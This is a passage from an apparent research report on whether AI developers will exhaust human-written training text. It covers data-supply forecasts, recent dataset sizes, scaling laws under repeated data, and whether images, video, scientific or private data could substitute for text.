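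The date also depends on how heavily developers overtrain. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which takes 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. Developers would then use the whole supply by 2027, in a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. That run would train a model of only 150 billion parameters on 300 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

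The factors of 5 and 100 come from a model of a company that maximises profit from a fixed budget for training and inference, and whose customers buy more tokens when the price falls or the quality rises. The company should stay close to 20 tokens per parameter if halving the price would roughly double demand, and overtrain about fivefold if it would quadruple demand. The factor of 100 requires customers to respond even more strongly to both price and quality. Villalobos and colleagues chose these responses as plausible examples and didn't estimate them from sales, so the 2025 date was a possible scenario and not their central forecast.

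Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10 and the 8-billion-parameter version by a factor of nearly 100. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overtrain their largest models least, because overtraining those costs the most.

### Why the 2022 forecast failed

The 2022 paper's forecast of demand was about right. The paper estimated the supply of high-quality text at around 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would need all of it by 2024. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens.

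Villalobos and colleagues had underestimated the supply because they assumed that good training data was a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and curated text is scarce. Later experiments found that models trained on carefully filtered web text could do better than models trained on curated collections, which raised their estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Other experiments found that developers could reuse text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes turn 10 trillion tokens into 100–250 trillion, most of the way to the new estimate.

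Raising the estimated supply thirtyfold delayed the forecast date by only four years. Finding more usable text would probably delay it again, but by less than the size of the increase might suggest. A revision could also move the date earlier, because the new estimate depends on a judgement that 10–40% of web text is worth using.

### Datasets in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the sizes of some recent training datasets. The figures come from a list compiled by Epoch AI, except for those from two developers' own reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

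| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | August 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

The largest of these datasets grew 2.4-fold in a year, exactly as forecast, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion in April 2025. Growth then stalled, and the largest dataset in 2026, DeepSeek's, held 33 trillion. If the trend had continued, the largest would have held 58 trillion tokens, counting from the paper's 10 trillion in 2024, or 86 trillion, counting from Llama 3.

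Epoch AI's list includes one much larger figure, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed this figure, and Epoch AI probably calculated it from an estimate of training compute. If it were right, one developer would already have used half of the effective supply of human text, or made up the difference with synthetic text.

The stall might mean that developers are running short of good text, but the table isn't enough to tell. It includes only models with downloadable weights, and their developers mostly have less compute than the leading American companies, which rarely publish the size of their datasets. By the 6-FLOP rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶, about fifty times as much.

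As a check on the compute-based projection, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the largest disclosed datasets of the same year. Epoch AI finds that the compute for the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so the text they need grows 2.2-fold. At that rate, a run would need 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028 and 400 trillion later that year, much as Villalobos and colleagues predicted. Demand could grow more slowly, however, because the compute that developers put into reinforcement learning doesn't require more web text.

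Extrapolating from the disclosed datasets gives a wider range of dates. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion in late 2028. They would reach it in early 2028 at 3.7-fold a year, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's list, and around the start of 2032 at about 1.5-fold a year, the average rate since Llama 3.

All these dates come from comparing the size of a dataset with a supply that counts text again each time a model trains on it. If DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are all distinct human text, they are a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct text worth using. But a published total can also include images, repeated text or text that a model wrote. Llama 4, for instance, handles images as well as text. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated pages but did not name its datasets or licences.

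Automatically generated pages also complicate the forecast, because the estimate of supply covers only human writing. If most new pages are generated automatically, the web can grow without adding much to the supply, and developers will have to discard more of each new crawl.

### Whether sparse models reach the limit sooner

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, but most large models are now sparse mixture-of-experts models. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that sparse models need much more text for the same compute.

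The essay relies on measurements published in January 2025. They indicated that a model that uses an eighth of its experts for each token does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model that uses one expert in 32 does best with about six times as many. One plausible reason is that each expert sees only a fraction of the text, so the dataset has to be larger for every expert to learn enough.

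For dense models, the essay starts from 40 tokens per parameter rather than 20, because Meta found 40 to be best for its own data when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying 40 by three and six gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. The table applies the 6-FLOP rule to each ratio. The third column uses a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the essay estimates OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, could carry out in 2026.

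| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trillion tokens) | Run that would use 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio | 20 | 115 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 163 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| One expert in 8 | 120 | 283 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| One expert in 32 | 240 | 400 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

A developer of very sparse models would therefore use the whole supply with a twelfth of the compute a developer of dense models would need. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, that brings the date when the supply is used up forward by about a year and a half. Counting from Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached the limit in mid-2026.

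The essay projects that a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP will be affordable by 2028 or 2029. A very sparse model trained with that much compute would need 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer could train on 100 trillion tokens fourteen times, but according to the essay, this would probably not work well, and companies will probably use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

Sparse models are common enough for this to matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. Kimi (2026) presents K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and Kimi puts its active parameters at 104 billion. At 240 tokens per active parameter, K3 would need 25 trillion tokens, which is well within the supply.

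DeepSeek went far beyond that ratio, with about 670 tokens per active parameter for V4-Pro and about 2,500 for the smaller V4-Flash. It may have overtrained both models to make them cheaper to run, so their ratios aren't evidence of what is best for training. But ratios this high would quickly exhaust the supply of text. A developer with Grok 4's compute that kept V4-Pro's ratio would need about 240 trillion tokens. Developers with the most compute have probably used fewer tokens per parameter, repeated their text or added synthetic data.

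The essay's argument for a text shortage is less certain than its arithmetic. The figure of 240 multiplies a result for sparse models by a result from Meta's dense model, which used different text and a hundredth of the compute in the example. Developers can also depart from the best ratio with little loss, since even a tenfold excess raises a dense model's training compute by only about 50%. A developer short of text could instead build a less sparse model. The essay calculates that a model using one expert in eight could be trained on 46 trillion distinct tokens, read six times.

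Readers of the essay also questioned how useful the remaining text would be. Developers have presumably used the best text first, so the next 100 trillion tokens might teach a model less than the previous 100 trillion. Scaling rules don't account for this because they assume that all the text comes from the same mix. Another reader replied that even repetitive text can help, because it gives the model more examples of things that rarely appear. Both could be right, in which case the supply would run out gradually, as each addition to the dataset would help less than the one before.

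### Copyright and access

Courts and publishers could prevent developers from using some text, but in 2024 Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to reduce the supply much. The main legal question was whether training a general-purpose model on published text counts as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Even if copyright holders won, the millions of people who own the rights to their blog posts would struggle to prove that a developer had used their posts, and few could afford to sue. Large publishers can sue, but they can also sell licences, as Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media did to OpenAI.

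Epoch AI expected restrictions to affect quality more than quantity, because books and newspapers have owners who can enforce their rights. In the 2022 estimate, curated sources made up about half of all good text, so losing them would have removed about half of that supply. The 2024 estimate relies on filtered web pages, so losing curated sources would remove a much smaller share of the tokens, though possibly some of the most useful ones.

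A restriction would have to be very broad to change the forecast date much. If developers lost half of all usable text, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only about nine or ten months sooner. But the largest compute-optimal training run would shrink to a quarter of its size, because its compute is proportional to the square of the amount of text.

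## Training when the amount of text is fixed

A developer that already trains on all its usable text can still use more compute in training by enlarging the model, making more passes over the same text, or training several models and combining them. Each method helps for a while, but the same improvement usually takes more compute than it would with fresh text.

### The loss formula

Researchers judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.73 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%.

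Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for loss to their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. If D can't grow, the third term is fixed, so the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β however large the model becomes.

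| | Hoffmann and colleagues' published values | Refitted values |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Data term at 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Lowest possible loss at 300 trillion tokens | 1.73 | 1.83 |

*Chinchilla Scaling* produced the refitted values and traced the problem with the originals to rounding and to fitting software that stopped too early. The two lowest possible losses differ mainly because of E, which no developer can change. The data term matters more here, and it is three times smaller in the refit. Neither value is reliable at 300 trillion tokens, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, a six-hundredth as many.

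Small differences in loss can matter a lot. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam-style benchmark.

### Enlarging the model

In a compute-optimal run, the model-size and data terms of the refitted formula are about equal. Training an infinitely large model on the same text would remove the model-size term and so roughly halve the loss above E. With unlimited text, a developer could get the same result by halving both terms, which would take about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, or about 50 times the compute (56 by a more exact calculation). The compute factor depends only on α and β, so it is the same for any amount of text.

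Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levelled off.

Getting close to that plateau takes far more compute than the gain is worth. The table uses the refitted formula and starts from a compute-optimal run, with all the extra compute going into a larger model.

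| Increase in training compute with text fixed | Increase that would do as much with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| No limit | 56 times |

The lower rows may be too optimistic. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula without five runs that had much higher losses than the formula could explain, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A model 100 times larger than the compute-optimal one would have about 0.2, so the formula is least reliable for the kind of model that a developer short of text would build.

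### Repeating the text

The standard work on repeating training text is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. In some experiments they held compute constant and varied how much of the text was distinct. In others they fixed the distinct text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes.

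Training on the same text a few times worked almost as well as training on new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. The two models' scores on language tasks didn't differ significantly.

To describe what happens with more passes, they replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of text:

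D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over the text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much. After 16 passes, another repeated token is worth 37% of a new one. The total value can't exceed that of 16 times the original text, however many passes are made. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that returns fall extremely fast after about 16 passes.

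Training repeatedly on a small dataset can greatly reduce loss, but it takes much more compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, the lowest loss was less than half that of a compute-optimal model trained on a single pass. Reaching that loss took 20 to 60 times as many parameters, a similar increase in passes, and about 7,000 times as much compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using Python code to make up for a shortage of text. Code could be half the dataset without hurting performance on language tasks, so a developer could double its dataset this way before repeating any text.

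#### When repetition does harm

In the effective-text formula, extra passes eventually become useless but never make a model worse. Real models can get worse because they overfit, meaning they start to memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the original loss formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, the number of repeats times the number of parameters per distinct token.

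This changes how a developer should use a large budget. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond some amount of compute, training a larger model for fewer passes works better. They tested both approaches on 500 million distinct tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better).

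| Compute | Choice from the effective-text formula | Perplexity | Choice from the penalty formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 550 million parameters, 6 passes | 18.65 | 700 million parameters, 5 passes | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 950 million parameters, 7 passes | 19.34 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 passes | 17.73 |

Under the older formula, doubling the compute produced a worse model.

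Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass over the same text was worth 87–102% as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Replaying one chunk several times before moving on to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out.

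Their results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. A frontier developer that has run out of text should therefore expect to make fewer passes as its models grow.

#### Whether four passes would still be safe at the frontier

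Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens assumes that repeating text in training makes it worth three to five times as much. Chai and Xiong's measurements fit the low end of that range. Five passes over a dataset, with repeated tokens worth half as much as fresh ones, are worth the same as one pass over three times as much fresh text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much less optimistic. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion distinct tokens, and found that repetition adds proportionally less as the dataset grows. By their formula, four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a compute-optimal amount of text, and larger runs should make fewer. If the formula held for 100 trillion distinct tokens, repetition could raise the effective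 stock to only about 110 trillion tokens, rather than 300 trillion, and developers would reach the limit about a year sooner.

That is an extrapolation to over 3,000 times as much text as Qin and colleagues used, and their exponents have wide margins of error. Chai and Xiong also argue that the method is fragile. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula, which turns small errors in loss into large errors in the equivalent amount of text. Chai and Xiong read the value from measured training curves and found that it rises with the number of tokens per parameter, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found. The direct measurements seem more trustworthy, but they also come from small models. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter run is better evidence that a few passes are safe in larger models, though its 44 billion tokens are a tiny fraction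 of the web.

### Training methods for scarce text

Most training methods are designed for scarce compute and plentiful text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how a developer should train a model when text is limited and compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as improved the results.

With the usual methods, more compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The main remedy was stronger regularisation, a term for any technique that discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that the model keeps only patterns the text repeatedly reinforces. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times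 the usual one. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random values and read the text in different orders. To predict a token, they averaged the models' outputs. At a large enough total size, several small models did better than one big one. They cite a theoretical explanation that each model tends to learn only some of the useful features in the data, so a group covers more of them.

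An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member, but distillation avoids most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mix of this text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
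|---|---|---|
| Usual methods, best result | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model, stronger weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, stronger weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Student distilled from the ensemble of eight | 3.36 | Measured |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | Measured |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

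The usual methods would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This saving is in addition to the gain from repeating the text, since the usual methods already included the best number of passes. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75.

If each member of the ensemble made 16 passes, as the team's tuning rule implies, even that saving took about 11,000 times as much compute as one pass with a compute-optimal model. A developer with unlimited text could have used the same compute to train on a dataset about 100 times larger.

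Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggested that the saving would stay about the same as datasets grew. But each curve was fitted to four dataset sizes, and 100 trillion tokens is about 60,000 times the largest.

They also tried the methods on an existing 3-billion-parameter model that they trained further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. Some of this gain came from fixing a poorly tuned baseline, since using smaller batches for each update raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition or ensembling. The mathematics result may still be the most useful one for developers today, because specialised text is already scarce.

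#### Follow-up work in 2026

Later studies have mostly confirmed the value of regularisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that randomly masking parts of the training text gave about the same gain as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text.

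*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine these methods for a given budget. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings, loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate to the size of the run and allowed ensembles, loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. It kept falling with more compute throughout the range they tested.

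Their results also suggest that a second model becomes worthwhile above about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 million tokens, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For 100 trillion, it would be about 6 × 10³⁰, over 100 times the compute that Villalobos and colleagues expect a run to use when it reaches the limit in 2028. This second figure is a very long extrapolation, since Baron and colleagues used at most 400 million distinct tokens. But it suggests that a frontier developer should first use larger models, a few more passes and better regularisation, and turn to ensembles much later.

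The newer experiments are no closer to frontier scale. Lovelace, Qin, Baron and their colleagues, and Chai and Xiong, all used models with at most 2.2 billion parameters. Slowrun, a benchmark for this kind of research, fixes the text at 100 million tokens, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (November 2026) tested its theory on models with 11 million to 170 million parameters. Researchers choose small datasets to see what happens when compute is thousands of times more plentiful than text, a ratio no one could afford with trillions of tokens.

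### The effect on compute budgets

When text is scarce, each improvement to a model takes more compute long before further improvement becomes impossible. The increase is small at first, because a second pass over the same text uses as much compute as a pass over fresh text and teaches the model nearly as much. After several passes, a repeated token still uses as much compute as a fresh one but teaches the model half as much or less.

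Chai and Xiong's experiments give a rough idea of when, without better methods, more compute stops helping on a fixed amount of text. With a billion distinct tokens, they predicted that loss would stop improving at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, which takes about 40 times as much compute as a single compute-optimal pass. The same ratio at 100 trillion distinct tokens would put the limit at around 10²⁹ FLOP, about twice the compute of the training run that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so better regularisation should raise the limit.

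A shortage of text also weakens the trade-off between training and inference, because overtraining needs a lot of text. If the text is fixed and the extra training compute goes into a larger model, each answer also takes more compute. In the earlier table, using 100 times the training compute would produce a model that took 100 times as much compute per token to run. With unlimited text, an equally good model would be only four or five times larger than the starting one. Enlarging the model also doesn't increase the years of work that its training compute could support, because those depend only on how many tokens it processed in training.

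Distillation could bring the compute needed to run the model back down, as it did for Kim and colleagues. The developer would then use inference compute to generate training text for a student model, and additional training compute to train it. It would spend more of its budget on research and less on serving each customer.

Better methods could also postpone the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved techniques cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that reduction comes from using text more efficiently, but they don't know how much. Demand for text is growing 2.4-fold a year, so even Kim and colleagues' full fivefold saving would delay the limit by less than two years. Methods would have to keep improving to delay it further.

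## Images, video, scientific and private data

Developers who run short of public text could train on other kinds of data. The web holds trillions of images and seconds of video, telescopes and gene sequencers record far more data than people write, and private messages may contain more text than the indexed web. How much this data would help a language model depends on how many tokens it amounts to and whether those tokens teach the model anything it would otherwise have learned from text.

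### Converting pictures into tokens

Before a model can train on an image, a program called an encoder has to turn the pixels into tokens. Some encoders use many more tokens than others. The encoder for the model Chameleon-34B used 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, while another used 32 for a smaller image.

To compare the stock of images and video with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image and each second of video as about 30 tokens. This is the geometric mean of about three tokens, which an earlier study had found to be the least information a small image carries, and the hundreds of tokens that encoders often use for an image.

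Epoch AI started from the 32-token encoder instead. Each of its tokens has 2¹¹ possible values and so carries 11 bits, compared with about 16 for a text token. An image is then worth about 32 × 11/16, or 22, text tokens. Epoch AI calls this conversion extremely rough and gives a range of 2 to 290.

The table applies these rates to Epoch AI's estimate that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. For comparison, the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text.

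| Tokens per image or second of video | Basis | Total (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI, low | 40 |
| 22 | Epoch AI, central | 440 |
| 30 | Villalobos and colleagues | 600 |
| 290 | Epoch AI, high | 5,800 |
| 1,024 | Chameleon's encoder | 20,480 |

The last row is a better guide to compute than to information, because a model has to process every token its encoder produces. A developer with an inefficient encoder could use a huge amount of compute on images without teaching the model much.

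The amount of video is uncertain too. Both estimates imply that YouTube holds roughly 10 trillion seconds. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the rest of the internet can't hold much more video. Villalobos and colleagues use the same figure but assume that other sites hold video in proportion to their traffic, which makes the total 14 times YouTube's. They also give 100 trillion tokens for YouTube, although their own inputs come to 300 trillion. Correcting this raises their estimate for all video from 1,350 trillion tokens to about 4,300 trillion, some twenty times what Epoch AI's central figures imply.

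### How far the stock would extend training

Epoch AI adds 50–100 trillion tokens for audio and concludes that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training, enough for runs ten times larger. But by its central figures, adding 400 trillion visual tokens and some audio to 500 trillion tokens of text only roughly doubles the data. Because compute grows with the square of the data, the largest run would then be about four times larger. Tripling the data would require around 50 tokens per image.

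Epoch AI estimates that developers will have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, after adjusting for data quality, repetition and growth of the web. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It assumes that the total doubles by 2030 and that developers discard 80% and train on the rest ten times. This overstates the gain from repetition because it counts all ten passes at full value.

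Epoch AI expected electricity and chips to limit the largest training run in 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens, which is more than the web's text but less than its text, images, video and audio combined. So whether data or electricity sets the limit in 2030 could depend on whether a visual token can replace a text token.

### Whether images and video improve text ability

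Recent experiments suggest that image data mostly can't replace text in training. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text. They trained some of these models on up to 75 billion more tokens of images with accompanying text, which hardly changed average scores on 16 text tests. A model trained on the mixture with the most images needed an estimated 17% more compute in total to match the text loss of a text-only model, but 10% less compute for the text, so the extra data did replace a little text.

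The small saving in the first study seems to have come from the captions and documents around the images, which are human text, and probably not from the images themselves. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, used the same mixture, but for half of the models they replaced every image with blank padding of the same length and kept the accompanying text. Loss on ordinary text differed by at most 0.13% between the two versions.

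Real images did improve one ability, spatial reasoning. On problems posed entirely in words, the largest model scored 44.3% with images and 39.9% with padding. The most consistent gains were in tracking positions, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. But the gap was only about 1.2 points for the next two sizes down, and one of the six sizes had no gain, so it's unclear whether the benefit grows with scale.

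Training on video without captions also seems to do little harm to a model's text prediction. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The model that also trained on video predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained on captioned images did worst, perhaps because captions differ so much from ordinary prose. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every model trained on a mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model.

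These models had to process twice as many tokens to reach about the same text ability. Developers can therefore add vision with little loss of language ability, but the extra compute does very little to improve language.

Images and text can also compete for a model's parameters. When Tong and colleagues replaced shared layers with separate ones for images and text, perplexity on text fell from 15.93 to 15.13, with no more compute per token. In a mixture-of-experts model with no fixed split of experts between images and text, most experts came to specialise in text.

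They also found that vision needs much more data than language for the same compute. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) similarly found that when images make up much of the data, training longer reduces loss faster than using a larger model. This weakens Epoch AI's estimate of feasible training runs, which applies 20 tokens per parameter to every kind of data. If the best ratio for a mixed dataset were 40, the same stock of data would support a run with only half the compute.

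There is less evidence on audio. *NaViL* (2025) describes earlier scaling laws for text, images and speech that include a term for how much these kinds of data help or hinder each other. Epoch AI cites evidence that training on speech and text together can beat training on either alone, but considers the research too sparse to rely on.

Transcribing audio is a more dependable way to use it. Epoch AI counts 143 million podcast episodes, or about 350 billion seconds. At three tokens a second, transcripts would add about a trillion tokens. If people talked throughout all 10 trillion seconds of online video, transcripts would add 30 trillion, a useful amount compared with the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text worth training on. The real figure must be lower, since many videos contain little speech and some transcripts are already online.

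### Scientific data

Scientific papers are already part of the text stock, but developers may be wasting some of their content. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training four existing models on a collection of scientific PDFs in two ways. They used either text extracted by software or images of the pages, from which the model learned to predict each successive patch.

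All four models scored 2.1 to 3.2 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after training on page images than after training on extracted text. The images took up about 20 billion tokens, compared with about 80 billion for the text. The advantage was largest for material full of figures, equations and tables, and disappeared for material that was mostly prose.

Part of the gap may arise because the extracted text was a weak comparison. For one of the models, Qwen 3.5, training on extracted text lowered the score from 77.8% to 76.2%, while training on page images raised it to 79.3%. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust token counts as a measure of value, because the page images taught the models more with a quarter of the tokens.

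Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. If all of it counted, the stock of raw scientific data would be about 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. But most of it is noise or repetition. For example, at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, and Epoch AI estimates that removing duplicates leaves only tens of trillions of tokens of biological sequences.

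Scientific data is useful for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of experimentally measured structures. Villalobos and colleagues consider it an open question whether training a language model on genomes or star surveys would help it with other subjects.

### Private messages and company records

Private text is the only one of these sources that is both very large and similar to what language models already train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms from user statistics. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one post and five comments a month, or roughly 100 trillion tokens in total over ten years. Dividing a platform's text by its share of web traffic gives an estimate for all platforms, which ranges from 140 trillion tokens (using Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (using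 Facebook). The central figure of 760 trillion could therefore easily be several times too high or too low.

For messaging, they multiplied the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 by 4.5 tokens per message and got 165 trillion tokens a year. This is probably too low, because the average message had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at their own rate of 0.8 words per token. That would make the total 260 trillion tokens a year. Email could add 625 trillion a year if a tenth of it is original.

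Adding text from social media platforms and messaging apps to a high estimate of the indexed web would give about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by around a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use much of this added text. They call training on it a grave violation of users' privacy and expect legal challenges. A model trained on it might also reveal personal details to strangers. Social media posts are likely to be worse training material than web pages. Several competing companies hold the data, so no single training run could include all of it.

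Company records are even more scattered, since each firm controls its own files. They may be most useful to a firm adapting a model for its own work, where a small amount of closely relevant data could help more than a large general collection.

### Paying experts and recording people at work

Hired writers can't make up for a general shortage of text, but developers could pay experts for small amounts of it. At the typing pace assumed earlier, ten thousand experts would write about 90 billion tokens a year, less than a thousandth of the usable web. If each earned $100,000 a year, a token would cost about one cent. The compute to train on a token costs about two thousandths of a cent, assuming a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 41 trillion tokens at $2 per chip-hour. An expert's token would have to be worth hundreds of ordinary ones to justify the price.

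In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable as models improve. Its examples are difficult problems with checkable answers, curated samples of good style, and code in programming languages that have little public code. It presents this as intuition, with little evidence. It also points out that if models become good at searching, developers will have less reason to collect facts that a search can find.

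Recordings of people using computers could provide much more data. At 30 tokens a second, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 216 million tokens, so recording a million office workers for a year would produce over 200 trillion. The useful amount would be far smaller, because a screen often barely changes from one second to the next. Recordings would also capture emails, customer details and passwords, so a developer would need the consent of employers as well as workers.

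A developer may not need many recordings of computer use. Tong and colleagues tested a similar kind of data, recordings of robots moving around. The model had to predict what a robot would see after a given movement. Training on 50 billion tokens of these recordings and 50 billion of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the recordings alone. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens, results stopped improving once the recordings made up about 1% of the total. Computer use may be different, since it involves long sequences of decisions.

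### What each source could add to a training run

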